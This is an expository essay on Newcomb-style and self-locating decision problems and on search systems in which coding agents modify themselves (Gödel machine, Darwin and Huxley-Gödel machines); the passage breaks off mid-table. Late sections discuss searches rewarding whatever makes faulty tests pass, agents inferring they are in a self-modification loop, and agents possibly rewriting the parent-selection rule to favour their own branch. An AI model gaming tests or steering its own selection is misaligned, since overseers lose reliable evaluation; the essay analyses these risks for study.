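# Newcomb-style and anthropic problems in agents that search over their own modifications

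## Newcomb's problem, self-location and the main decision theories

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will bring about. Most of it assumes that the agent is separate from the world it acts on. A program that can modify itself doesn't fit this assumption. When it picks a successor (any later version to which it hands control), the value of the choice depends on what the successor does, so the program has to predict something that reasons much as it does. Other parties may already have predicted the program, since anyone with a copy of its code can run it. Do these facts change what the program should choose, or is picking a successor just ordinary planning?

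*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls agents "embedded" when they are smaller than their environment, are made of the same stuff as it, and can reason about and improve themselves. Such an environment may contain copies of the agent or reliable predictions of it. Some programs generate a tree of modified versions of themselves, so their environment contains many near-copies. The puzzles about prediction and copying are older than these programs and are usually introduced with Newcomb's problem, which involves a choice about two boxes.

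### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969, an agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a good record examined the agent earlier and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to one-box. The agent knows all of this, and nobody can now change the boxes' contents.

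| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for two boxes is a dominance argument. Whatever the predictor put in the opaque box, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only that one. The agent's choice cannot change the contents, because the predictor has already acted. So the agent should take both.

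The case for one box compares averages. Let R be the probability that the predictor is right, and suppose it is the same for people who take one box and people who take two. The expected winnings are then:

- one box: R × 1,000,000
- both boxes: 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

One-boxing has the higher average payoff when 2,000,000 × R is greater than 1,001,000, that is, when R is above 0.5005. Neal (2026) derives this threshold in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* and points out how low it is, since a predictor who is right 50.05% of the time is hardly better than a coin toss. The threshold is low because the large prize M is so much bigger than the small prize K. It equals ½ + K/(2M), which is still only 55% when M is ten times K. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses an accuracy of 99%, at which one-boxing is worth $990,000 on average and two-boxing $11,000.

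These averages are easiest to defend as a judgement made in advance. A way of acting is *ex ante optimal* if it is best as judged before the agent enters the problem, counting its effects on predictors and copies. If a predictor will read an agent's code and is more than 50.05% accurate, the programmer should write a one-boxer. Defenders of two-boxing can agree, but they deny that this settles what the agent should do once the boxes are in front of it. It also matters that the predictor reads the code. If it relied instead on an outward sign that merely correlates with one-boxing, such as the name of the firm that built the program, rewriting the program would not change the prediction, and the threshold would be irrelevant.

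Newcomb's problem does not require a supernatural predictor. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, give the examples of employers who guess whether an employee is trustworthy and parents who guess what their children intend. Such guesses are far from perfect but much better than chance, which is enough to create the problem when the stakes are high enough. A predictor of software may be much more accurate, because it may have the source code.

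### Four ways of deciding

Two theories dominate the older literature. Everitt and colleagues set them out in a common notation, in which s is the hidden state of the world (here, whether the opaque box is full), a is an act, e is an outcome and u(e) is its utility. Under both theories the agent picks the act with the highest expected utility. They part over a single factor:

- *Evidential decision theory* (EDT): maximise Σ P(e | a) u(e), where P(e | a) = Σ P(e | s, a) P(s | a)
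- *Causal decision theory* (CDT): maximise Σ P(e | do(a)) u(e), where P(e | do(a)) = Σ P(e | s, a) P(s)

The first sum in each line runs over outcomes and the second over states. An EDT agent treats its own act as evidence about the state, so it uses P(s | a). Taking one box is strong evidence that the opaque box is full, so the agent takes one box. For a CDT agent, "do(a)" means setting the act from outside without changing anything the act does not cause. Its credence that the opaque box is full is therefore the same P(s) whichever act it considers. The dominance argument then applies, and the agent takes both boxes.

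The smoking lesion problem counts against EDT, even though EDT might look better than CDT if judged only by winnings in Newcomb's problem. In this case, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. Under a simple version of EDT, an agent that enjoys smoking and cannot tell whether it has the lesion abstains because smoking would be evidence of the lesion, even though abstaining does not lower its risk of cancer. A CDT agent smokes, and nearly everyone thinks that is the right choice. Some defenders of EDT reply that the agent can notice its own craving, after which smoking provides no further evidence about the lesion, but the same reasoning tends to lead them to two-box in Newcomb's problem.

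Yudkowsky and Soares want an agent that smokes and also takes one box. Their *functional decision theory* (FDT) has the agent choose as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted:

- FDT: maximise E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

V is utility, x is what the agent has observed, P is its beliefs, and G is a graph of dependencies, including logical ones. The formula is the same as CDT's except that it intervenes on the result of a computation instead of on the physical act. Two working calculators must give the same answer to the same sum, though neither affects the other. The agent and an accurate model of it inside the predictor are related in the same way, so the FDT agent compares only taking one box that is probably full with taking both when that box is probably empty, and it takes one. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion contains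 no model of the agent, so the agent smokes. G is the theory's weak spot, because nobody has a satisfactory method for working out what would be different if a fixed computation had given another result. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this may be the theory's largest open problem.

*Updateless decision theory* (UDT) is older than FDT and shares much of its motivation. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asks the reader to take the place of a program that knows its own source code and must return some output for the input it has received. The program should weigh each possible output by its consequences in every place where the program, or anything logically equivalent to it, runs on that input. It never explicitly updates its probabilities on the input. In the form now usual, the agent selects a complete rule at the outset:

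- UDT: choose the rule f that maximises Σ P(E | f) U(E), with P as it stood before any observation, then do whatever f prescribes for the observation received

E ranges over whole histories of the world, and U gives the utility of each. In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box is full when the agent's rule is "take one box", so a UDT agent takes one box.

### Acts and policies

A rule of this kind is a *policy*, which specifies what the agent does for each thing it might observe. In the plain Newcomb problem, the agent has nothing relevant to observe, so it makes little difference whether it chooses an act or a policy. The difference matters in counterfactual mugging, which Dai writes out as a short program. An agent starts with $100, and a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks for the $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have handed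 over the $100 on heads.

An agent whose policy is to pay ends with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. An agent whose policy is to refuse ends with $100 either way. Once the coin has landed heads, paying loses $100 and gains nothing, so an agent that takes account of the coin before choosing the best act keeps its money. CDT and EDT agents both do this, but UDT agents pay.

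Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that selecting policies can only help. An agent that chooses among policies can choose the one that responds to each observation in the usual way whenever that is best, but an agent that always updates first cannot imitate the policy-chooser. This is correct about ex ante value, but it will not persuade a critic who thinks that the $10,000 stops being a reason for anything once the coin has landed heads. FDT as written above chooses acts, but Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that chooses policies, which is very close to UDT.

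Newcomb's problem is one instance of a general class of problems in which outcomes can depend on the agent's policy as well as its acts. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice in machine learning, the current state and act fix the probabilities of the next state and of the reward. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) adds the policy as a further argument. In its Newcomblike decision process, the transition is T(s, a, π) and the reward is R(s, a, s′, π), where s′ is the next state and π is the agent's policy, which may be random. The paper's everyday example is a self-driving car whose policy affects how other people drive. If the car drives carefully on a single randomly chosen day, other drivers treat it like any other car, but if the whole fleet has a reputation for caution, people cut in front of it even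 when it is not being especially cautious.

Their version of Newcomb's problem has one state and smaller prizes. Let p be the probability that the policy takes one box. The predictor puts 10 in the opaque box with probability p, and the transparent box always holds 5. For any fixed policy, one-boxing has an expected reward of 10p and two-boxing 10p + 5. The expected reward of the policy as a whole is p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5), which simplifies to 5 + 5p and is highest at p = 1. The best policy therefore always takes one box, even though two-boxing has an expected reward 5 higher under any fixed policy. Work on learning agents still starts from this form of the problem. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites it as the reason for methods that evaluate policies directly.

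### A dispute that has not closed

Philosophers have never agreed on the right answer. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% of 931 respondents favoured two boxes and 21.3% favoured one. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal, grants that most people who take one box end up with a million, but holds that taking both is still rational. On this view, the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor rewards a predicted act, whatever reasoning leads to it, and that any agent is free to perform that act.

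Neal blames the stalemate on vagueness about how the predictor works. He describes predictors that someone with enough money and few scruples could set up today. Such a predictor sorts people into categories, such as philosophy graduate students, and predicts that each will do what most people in the category have done before. A person's choice and the contents of the box are then correlated because they share causes like schooling or temperament, much as smoking and cancer are correlated because the lesion causes both. Neal concludes that the person should take both boxes.

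To sharpen the intuition, he constructs an impersonal version in which the predictor fills everyone's box if most people in the population are one-boxers, and nobody's otherwise. Suppose participants know that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, think both equally likely, and regard themselves as typical. By Bayes' rule, someone who takes one box should be 80% confident that it is full, so a straightforward EDT agent takes one box. Yet every two-boxer in that population leaves with $1,000 more than every one-boxer, so one-boxers can't defend their choice by saying that they end up richer.

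This argument is strong against EDT but weaker against FDT. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's criterion, a correlation that comes from shared schooling is merely statistical, so an FDT agent could take both boxes here for roughly Neal's reason. Neal and FDT's proponents might then agree about predictors that rely on outward signs but still disagree about a predictor that models the agent's reasoning. A predictor that has the agent's source code is of the second kind, and Neal answers that case differently.

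### Not knowing which one you are

Neal argues that a predictor would have to simulate people's thoughts in detail to be right about them 99.99% of the time. If he is right that such a simulation would itself be conscious, a participant who is thinking the problem over cannot tell whether she is the real participant or the simulation. Taking one box loses $1,000 if she is real, but causes the predictor to put in the million if she is the simulation. If she considers the two equally likely and cares about the real participant's winnings either way, her expected gain from one-boxing is half of $1,000,000 minus half of $1,000, or $499,500. Her choice causes all of this gain, so CDT now favours one box.

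The result depends on the assumption that the simulation cares about the real participant. A simulation indifferent to the participant's fate would have no reason to give up the $1,000, and CDT and EDT would disagree again. Neal also does not extend his conclusion to software. He notes that one could predict a digital participant perfectly by running a copy on a faster machine, but he doubts that the right decision for an AI must match the right one for a human, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs amount to two conscious beings or one. The arithmetic seems to require only an agent that is unsure which run it is and assigns a probability to each possibility, whether or not that agent is conscious.

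A belief of that sort is called a *self-locating belief*. It concerns which person, copy or moment one is, rather than what the world is like. The standard test case is Sleeping Beauty. On Sunday, experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She cannot tell the wakings apart. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

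Halfers answer ½. They argue that the coin is fair and that Beauty has learned nothing that bears on it, since she knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once with exactly this experience. Thirders answer ⅓. They argue that she might be in any of three wakings (Monday after heads, Monday after tails, Tuesday after tails), only one of which follows heads, and that all three would occur equally often if the experimenters repeated the procedure many times.

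Beauty's bets don't neatly settle what her credence should be, because they also depend on what she thinks her choice controls. Suppose that at every waking she may pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the coin landed tails. Always buying loses 60 cents after heads and gains 80 cents after tails (two tickets, 40 cents each), so it gains 10 cents on average and is the optimal policy ex ante. A thirder thinks tails has probability ⅔ and buys. A halfer who considers one ticket alone values it at 50 cents and refuses. But a halfer who reasons that she will make the same decision at both wakings counts both tickets after tails, expects to gain 10 cents, and buys. A UDT agent can work out the policy on Sunday without asking what day it is.

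### Reflective consistency

Unlike most agents, a program that writes its successor can replace the decision theory it uses. A theory is *reflectively consistent* if an agent using it would not choose to replace it. CDT is not reflectively consistent, because an agent that learns today that a predictor will scan it tomorrow has a causal reason to turn itself into a one-boxer tonight. Soares and Fallenstein describe the theory as "unstable under reflection". EDT has the same kind of trouble with counterfactual mugging. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference entry on the theory, observes that CDT and EDT agents both refuse to pay when the time comes, though both would have seen the value of agreeing if someone had asked them beforehand. UDT is reflectively consistent almost by construction, since its agents already follow the policy they would have picked in advance.

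Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the correct decision theory must not give an agent reason to make itself decide differently in future. Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept that a rational agent may have such a reason and don't consider that a defect.

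## How a program searches over modifications of itself

A program that can replace its own way of deciding has to find a replacement and judge whether it is an improvement. The best-known theoretical proposal relies on proof, while more recent systems rely on testing. In the theoretical proposal, one program both acts and rewrites itself, but in the tested systems an outer process manages a collection of versions. Whether the program or the outer process makes the choices partly determines whether the puzzles about prediction and copying arise.

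### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It starts with a problem solver, which may be quite poor, and a proof searcher. The problem solver interacts with the environment and collects rewards. The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites and tries to prove theorems about them, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own initial code, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and the goal. A typical goal is the expected sum of future rewards:

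- u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the machine's internal state, Env is the state of the environment, r is the reward at each moment and T is the end of the machine's life. The machine carries out a rewrite when it finds a proof that, at a stated time t₁,

- u(switch to the new code at t₁) > u(do not switch at t₁)

The machine has a single lifetime, so time spent on proofs is time not spent earning rewards. The axioms therefore account for the time every computation takes, including the proof search. The time t₁ lies slightly in the future because checking a proof and making the switch also take time. If the machine cannot be ready by t₁, it abandons the switch.

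The right-hand side of the inequality, the value of not switching, already includes the value of any better rewrites the machine may find later, because a machine that does not switch goes on searching. A proof of the inequality therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting for any alternative that the searcher might find. Schmidhuber calls this result global optimality, and it holds as long as the axioms are consistent. The proof does not have to calculate either utility. To justify doubling the speed of one of its own subroutines, for instance, the machine only has to show that the time saved over its remaining life exceeds the time needed to make the edit.

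The machine must ignore every improvement that it cannot prove to be one. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, and limited time and memory put many more beyond proof in practice. Proofs about a successor that itself relies on proofs raise a further difficulty. The practical obstacle is worse for present-day software. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a program built around a language model. Whether the tool helps depends on the task and on how the model was trained, and nobody has axioms from which to derive the answer.

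### From proof to testing

Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the proof with an experiment. Their Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) works on coding agents, which are programs that give a language model the tools and instructions it needs to read, write and run code. The DGM changes the code around the language model but not the model itself. It starts with one agent that has a tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, it selects an agent, has that agent modify its own code to produce a child, and tests the child on programming tasks. The child joins an archive if it runs and can still edit code.

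The tasks come from two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from public software projects, and hidden tests check whether the agent has fixed each one. Polyglot has exercises in several programming languages. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that scores higher on these kinds of tasks will also be better at modifying itself, because modifying itself is also a coding task.

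The archive makes up for something that the DGM lost when it gave up proof. A Gödel machine can accept a rewrite knowing that waiting would be worse, but a good test result gives no such assurance, and a search that builds only on its best result so far can get stuck. The DGM therefore keeps weak agents as well as strong ones, and selects an agent with a probability proportional to

- 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

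where α is the share of tasks the agent solved and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. The first factor favours high scorers and the second favours agents that the search has not used much. Every agent with an imperfect score keeps some chance of selection.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark. The archive mattered a great deal. When Zhang and colleagues had the search always build on the latest working version, it reached only 23.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and when it always built on the best version, it reached 39.7%. Two of the eventual winner's ancestors had scored worse than their own parents. Self-modification mattered too, since the search reached only 39.0% when the original agent wrote every new version.

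### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

If a low-scoring agent can be the ancestor of the best one, an agent's own score may be a poor guide to whether it is worth modifying. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to the DGM and to a similar system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA; Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025). The paper's alternative, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), scores an agent by what its descendants achieve.

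HGM treats the archive as a tree. The initial agent is the root, and every other agent is a child of the agent that produced it. Wang and colleagues call an agent and all its descendants a *clade*, a term they take from the biologist Julian Huxley. Each version of the program in the tree is a *node agent*. The *search procedure* is the outer process that has access to the whole tree and chooses what to do next.

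The search procedure can either have a node agent modify itself, which adds a child to the tree, or evaluate a node agent on one more task. SICA and the DGM test each new child on a batch of tasks as soon as it exists, so an agent that fails nine tasks in a row may go on using up tests while a more promising older agent gets none. HGM separates the decision to modify from the decision to evaluate, and stops when its budget runs out.

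The quantity that HGM would like to know about each agent is its *clade metaproductivity* (CMP):

- CMP(T, a) = E[ U(the agent that the search would select from C(T′, a)) ]

T is the present tree, and a is the agent under consideration. T′ is the finished tree, C(T′, a) is a's clade within it, and U is the share of tasks that an agent solves. The expectation is over the ways the search might continue after modifying a. CMP is thus the expected score of the agent that the search finds in that clade and that is best by its final criterion. It depends on the search procedure as well as on the agent, since a search that later neglects a promising branch will find less in it. Wang and colleagues prove that, under some restrictive assumptions, knowing CMP exactly would be enough to reproduce a Gödel machine's choices.

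The HGM paper also defines a broader quantity, global metaproductivity, in which the search may select its final agent from anywhere in the tree. This is closer to the search's ultimate goal, because modifying one agent may affect what the search does with others. But it is hard to estimate, so HGM uses CMP instead.

No search has exact knowledge of CMP either. HGM estimates it by pooling the test results of the whole clade:

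- estimated CMP(a) = successes in a's clade / (successes + failures in a's clade)

The procedure then runs as follows.

1. Compare the number of agents in the tree with N^0.6, where N is the number of tests so far. If the tree is no larger than this, modify an agent, and otherwise evaluate one.
2. To choose an agent to modify, draw a random number for each agent from the distribution Beta(τ(1 + S), τ(1 + F)), where S and F are the successes and failures in its clade. The agent with the highest draw produces a child.
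3. To choose an agent to evaluate, do the same with each agent's own successes and failures. The agent with the highest draw attempts one more task, and the result counts towards its own record and towards the clade of every ancestor.
4. When the budget runs out, return the agent with the best record of its own, after an allowance for uncertainty.

The exponent in step 1 keeps the tree small relative to the number of tests. After 800 tests, the tree has about 800^0.6 ≈ 55 agents, which is between 14 and 15 tests per agent on average. Steps 2 and 3 use Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing among options whose success rates are uncertain. With τ equal to 1, the Beta distribution describes what someone with no initial opinion about a success rate should believe after seeing the results. An agent with few results has a wide distribution, so the number drawn from it is sometimes high,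 and this keeps the search exploring. In the experiments, τ was the total budget divided by the remaining budget, so it started at 1 and rose as the budget ran down. A higher τ narrows the distributions, which makes the search choose the options that look best more often.

CMP affects which agents produce children, but step 4 chooses the agent to return by its own results and ignores its descendants. Wang and colleagues describe the winner as the agent whose estimated success rate is highest at a chosen percentile. At a low percentile, such as the first, an agent that passed 70 of 100 tests beats one that passed 8 of 10. There is a 99% chance that the first agent's true success rate is above roughly 0.58, but for the second agent that threshold is about 0.43.

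### A worked example

Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests and its two children pass 5 and 4. Agent B passes 4, but its two children pass 7 and 8.

| | Own score | Children's scores | Clade score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 6/10 | 5/10, 4/10 | 15/30 = 0.50 |
| Agent B | 4/10 | 7/10, 8/10 | 19/30 = 0.63 |

A is the better programmer, but B's self-modifications have turned out better. Under the DGM's formula, A is about 2.7 times as likely as B to be the next parent, because A has the higher score and both have two children. When τ is 1, HGM draws a number for A from Beta(16, 16) and one for B from Beta(20, 12), and B's number is higher about 85% of the time. When only a tenth of the budget remains and τ has reached 10, B's number is higher more than 99% of the time.

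The children are also candidates to be the next parent. A child with no descendants is the only member of its clade, so B's better child has a clade score of 8/10 and is the most likely of these six agents to be chosen. The DGM would also be most likely to choose it. The two systems differ mainly in which ancestor they return to when they start another branch.

The example also shows a weakness in the estimator, which averages a clade's test results, while CMP concerns the clade's best agent. A clade of three agents that pass 9, 2 and 1 of 10 tests would score 12/30, below A's 15/30, even though it contains the best agent. HGM addresses this by testing strong agents more often. If the best agent takes 40 more tests and passes 36, the clade's score rises to 48/70, or 0.69. The estimate moves towards the best agent's score, but only after the search has used tests to identify that agent.

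### Results

Wang and colleagues compared HGM with the DGM and SICA on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified and on Polyglot. All three systems started from the same agent, used the same language models and had at most 800 test runs. After the searches, Wang and colleagues also checked how well each system's estimate of an agent's promise predicted the best success rate among that agent's descendants, excluding the agent itself. SICA and the DGM use the agent's own score as the estimate, while HGM uses the clade score. For this check, they removed the agent's own results and the whole branch containing its best descendant from the clade score, so that the estimate would not include the result it was meant to predict.

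| | Correlation, SWE-bench subset | Correlation, Polyglot | Final score, SWE-bench subset | Final score, Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | – | – | 40.0% | 20.3% |
| SICA | 0.444 | 0.274 | 50.0% | 25.4% |
| DGM | 0.285 | 0.383 | 53.3% | 27.1% |
| HGM | 0.778 | 0.626 | 56.7% | 30.5% |

The correlations in the table give more weight to agents with more test results. They support the claim that an agent's own score is a rather weak predictor of how its descendants perform. It is less certain how much better the clade score predicts this. Without the weighting, HGM's correlation on the SWE-bench subset falls to 0.512, not far above SICA's 0.444, although on Polyglot it rises to 0.873. Each system also built its own tree, so the correlations come from different sets of agents.

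The differences in final score are small. HGM solved only two more of the 60 tasks than the DGM, and Wang and colleagues give no error bars. When Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM three times on Polyglot, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points, so a lead of about 3 points could easily be luck. SICA's result on the SWE-bench subset is also hard to interpret because the program ran into repeated errors after 360 tests. The reduction in computation is more convincing. HGM used 517 processor-hours on the SWE-bench subset against the DGM's 1,231, and 347 on Polyglot against 2,385, but part of this reduction comes from running tests and modifications in parallel rather than from the clade score.

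In a larger run of 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks, HGM raised an initial agent's score from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested the resulting agent on SWE-bench Lite, a related set of 300 tasks, replacing GPT-5 mini with the larger GPT-5. It solved 57.3%, against 56.7% for the best human-designed agent on the official list, which used a different model. On the 207 tasks that do not also appear in SWE-bench Verified, it solved 48.8%, against 48.3%, a difference of one task. In an earlier preprint of the paper, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) reported 47.8% for their agent on those 207 tasks, which put it one task behind. These results support saying that the agent matches the best human design, but not that it beats it.

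OpenAI, which introduced SWE-bench Verified in 2024, announced in February 2026 that it was no longer useful for measuring coding ability. The Decoder reported the decision in "OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on". OpenAI's audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks benchmarks, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026 on its page "SWE-bench Verified". Wang and colleagues, already aware of worries about contamination, also tested their agent on a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench-Live Lite, where it solved 27.0% of the tasks against a previous best of 24.7%.

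These problems distort the absolute scores more than the comparison between search procedures, since all three systems were run on the same tasks with the same models. They do not affect the Polyglot results. But a search that selects for passing tests will also select for whatever gets a faulty test to pass, and the clade score counts those passes along with the genuine ones.

### Systems from 2026

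The Mendel Gödel Machine (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) judges agents by their descendants, using the same clade scores as HGM, but mainly changes the evidence behind each modification. According to Liu and colleagues, earlier systems based each edit on a record of one agent attempting one task, usually a recent failure. Theirs can also compare the agent's attempts at two different tasks, or compare its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another branch. In the second case, the agent looks for something useful in the other agent's behaviour and works out its own version instead of copying the code.

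Comparison is useful because it narrows down the possible causes of a failure. Suppose a failed task depends on ten features of the agent's code, one of which is broken. An editor that picks a feature at random finds the fault one time in ten. If a second failed task shares only four of those features, and the same fault caused both failures, an editor that picks among those four finds it one time in four. Liu and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, though it assumes the comparisons are sound, and two failures may have different causes. In their experiments, modifying the code around a fairly small open model raised its Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%.

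The system also changes which tests count towards a clade's score. When it chooses a new task for an agent, it favours tasks that some agent has already failed. This creates more opportunities for comparison, but agents tested late in the search may face harder tasks than those tested early. A lower clade score might then partly reflect the choice of tasks.

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, also let the evaluators evolve along with the agents. The pseudocode in University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) shows how clade scores can work when an evaluator scores the results. The search uses the clade score to pick an agent to test, gives it the role and task in which it has the fewest measurements, and has a frozen evaluator score the result. HGM, by contrast, uses the clade score only to decide which agent to modify, and picks agents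 to test by their own results. Scores stay comparable while the evaluator is frozen. Once it changes, successes from before and after the change may no longer mean the same thing, so adding them together is harder to justify.

### What a node agent knows about the tree

In all these systems, the search procedure holds the information that matters for judging descendants. It counts successes and failures, chooses which agents modify themselves, and selects the agent to return at the end. A node agent chooses only how to change its own code when it is selected. It does not control whether the search tests its child or whether that child ever has children.

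Zhang and colleagues write in their main text that each parent in the DGM analyses its own test logs and proposes its own improvement. In the version they ran, a separate language model, OpenAI's o1, did this. It received the agent's code, the log of a failed attempt, the problem, the agent's solution, the hidden tests and their results. It then wrote a proposal for a single improvement, which the node agent received as an ordinary programming task. None of this material included the scores of other agents, the shape of the tree or the rule for selecting parents.

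HGM's code is adapted from the DGM's, and the search procedure keeps the clade counts. Nothing in Wang and colleagues' account suggests that a node agent learns its own clade score. By contrast, they describe SICA as giving the modifying agent access to the entire search history.

| System | How the search picks an agent to modify | What the modifying agent has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| SICA | Highest score so far | The entire history |
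| DGM | Own score and number of working children | A proposal based on its own failed attempt |
| HGM | Success rate of its clade | Its own code and, according to Liu and colleagues, a single attempt |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Success rate of its clade | One or two of its own attempts, or one of its own and one from another branch |

A node agent may still learn something about its situation from its own code. Wang and colleagues found that many agents saved their edits in a file, often under a fixed name, which their descendants inherited and edited in turn, so records of changes came to contain records of earlier changes. An agent that reads such a file can learn about its ancestors, but not about rival branches or how its clade is doing. One of the files they print shows that the agent's code had an option to run in a self-improvement mode, and a line of help text explaining it. A capable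 language model that read this could work out that it was part of a system for modifying itself.

It is unclear whether any node agent has used such clues to plan for its descendants. Wang and colleagues describe one agent as "self-motivated" because its new code was meant to carry out several rounds of self-modification in a single step. The code they print diagnoses errors and records messages about the repairs it "would attempt", but it does not make those repairs, so it is weak evidence of an agent looking ahead to later versions of itself.

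The division of labour between search procedure and node agent is a design choice. Zhang and colleagues kept the DGM's archive and its rule for selecting parents outside the code that agents can edit, and left letting agents edit them to future work. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a later system, Hyperagents, as making the modification procedure itself editable. An agent in such a system can change how it produces its children as well as what they are like. If the editable part also included the choice of parents, a node agent could rewrite the rule for choosing between its own branch and the others.

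## The view that choosing a successor is ordinary planning

When a program installs a successor, it causes one piece of software to start running and another to stop. On the view that this is ordinary planning, decision theory needs no other description of the event. The agent should compare the expected results of installing each possible successor, counting "no change" as an option, and choose the best. Someone who hires a manager faces the same kind of choice. A successor that reasons much as the agent does may be easier or harder to predict than a manager, but any planning problem involves prediction.

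Defenders of this view can accept that Newcomb-style problems exist. They claim that an agent with a good enough model of the world can handle these problems when it decides what to install, using the same expected-utility calculation it uses for everything else. For example, even a planner who considers only causal effects has a reason to become a one-boxer before a predictor's scan, because the modification causes the reward.

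Schmidhuber's Gödel machine already treats rewriting itself as ordinary planning. The theory behind the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) provides the most exact support for this view in the case of programs that search a tree of modified versions of themselves.

### Clade metaproductivity as the value of a choice

In Theorem 1 of the HGM paper, Wang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, exact values of clade metaproductivity (CMP) would be enough to reproduce a Gödel machine's choices.

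The machine has two agents, a parent and its newest child, and b modifications left. It may accept the child, which then becomes the parent, or reject it and keep the old parent. The agent it keeps then modifies itself, which produces a new child and reduces b by one. When b reaches zero, the machine returns either the current parent or the current child. Its only reward is U, the share of tasks that the returned agent solves.

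The proof shows that CMP here equals a standard quantity in reinforcement learning, the state-action value Q. Q is the expected final reward from making a particular choice now and following a policy π afterwards.

1. Suppose the machine keeps agent a. It cannot go back to any agent it has discarded, so every agent it meets from then on descends from a.
2. The final parent and the final child therefore both belong to a's clade.
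3. The agent that the machine would select from a's clade is then simply the agent that it returns, so CMP(a) equals Q(keep a).

Choosing a successor requires no principle beyond maximising expected reward. The machine can look up the CMP of the parent and the child and keep the agent with the higher value, or the parent if they are equal, as the original Gödel machine does.

### Working backwards from the last modification

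The value of keeping an agent looks circular, however, because it depends on what the machine will choose later, and what it should choose later depends on the values of those choices.

Choosing a successor can be ordinary planning, as a small example shows. The root agent scores 0.50, its child scores 0.45, and the machine has one modification left. If it rejects the child, the root modifies itself again, and the machine can return an agent that scores 0.50 or one that scores 0.52. If it accepts the child, the child modifies itself, and the choice is between 0.45 and 0.60. The machine should therefore accept the child, even though the child is a worse programmer than the root. It doesn't need a theory of its future self to work this out, because the only decision left after the modification is which of two finished agents to return, and it will return the better one.

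If the outcome is uncertain, the machine uses expected scores. Suppose the first child's own child would score 0.60 with probability q and 0.30 otherwise. If it would score 0.30, the machine keeps the first child, which scores 0.45, so accepting the first child is worth 0.60q + 0.45(1 − q). This exceeds 0.52 when q is above about 0.47.

With two modifications left, the later choice starts to matter. Suppose the machine knows the following about the next round. After a rejection, the root's third child would score 0.51, while the second child (0.52) would have a child that scores 0.63. After an acceptance, the first child's second child would score 0.55, and the grandchild (0.60) would have a child that scores 0.58. The final scores are then:

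| Choice now | If the machine rejects the next child | If the machine accepts the next child |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the first child | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Accept the first child | 0.55 | 0.60 |

If the machine will reject the next child, it should accept the first, because 0.55 is more than 0.51. If it will accept the next child, it should reject the first, because 0.63 is more than 0.60. In this case the right first choice depends on the later policy, but the machine can settle that policy before choosing. When one modification remains, accepting is better in both rows, so the machine will accept then and should reject the first child now.

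The general rule has the same structure. Write V for the value of having parent p and child c with b modifications left:

- V₀(p, c) = max( U(p), U(c) )
- V_b(p, c) = the larger of E[ V_(b−1)(p, new child of p) ] and E[ V_(b−1)(c, new child of c) ]

Each value depends only on values with a smaller budget, so the calculation stops after b steps. This is backward induction, the usual way to solve a decision problem with a known last step. Without a known last step, backward induction has no starting point, and some self-prediction problems remain circular.

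### What the assumptions exclude

The result depends on six assumptions, each of which simplifies the Gödel machine's original situation.

| Assumption | What it excludes |
|---|---|
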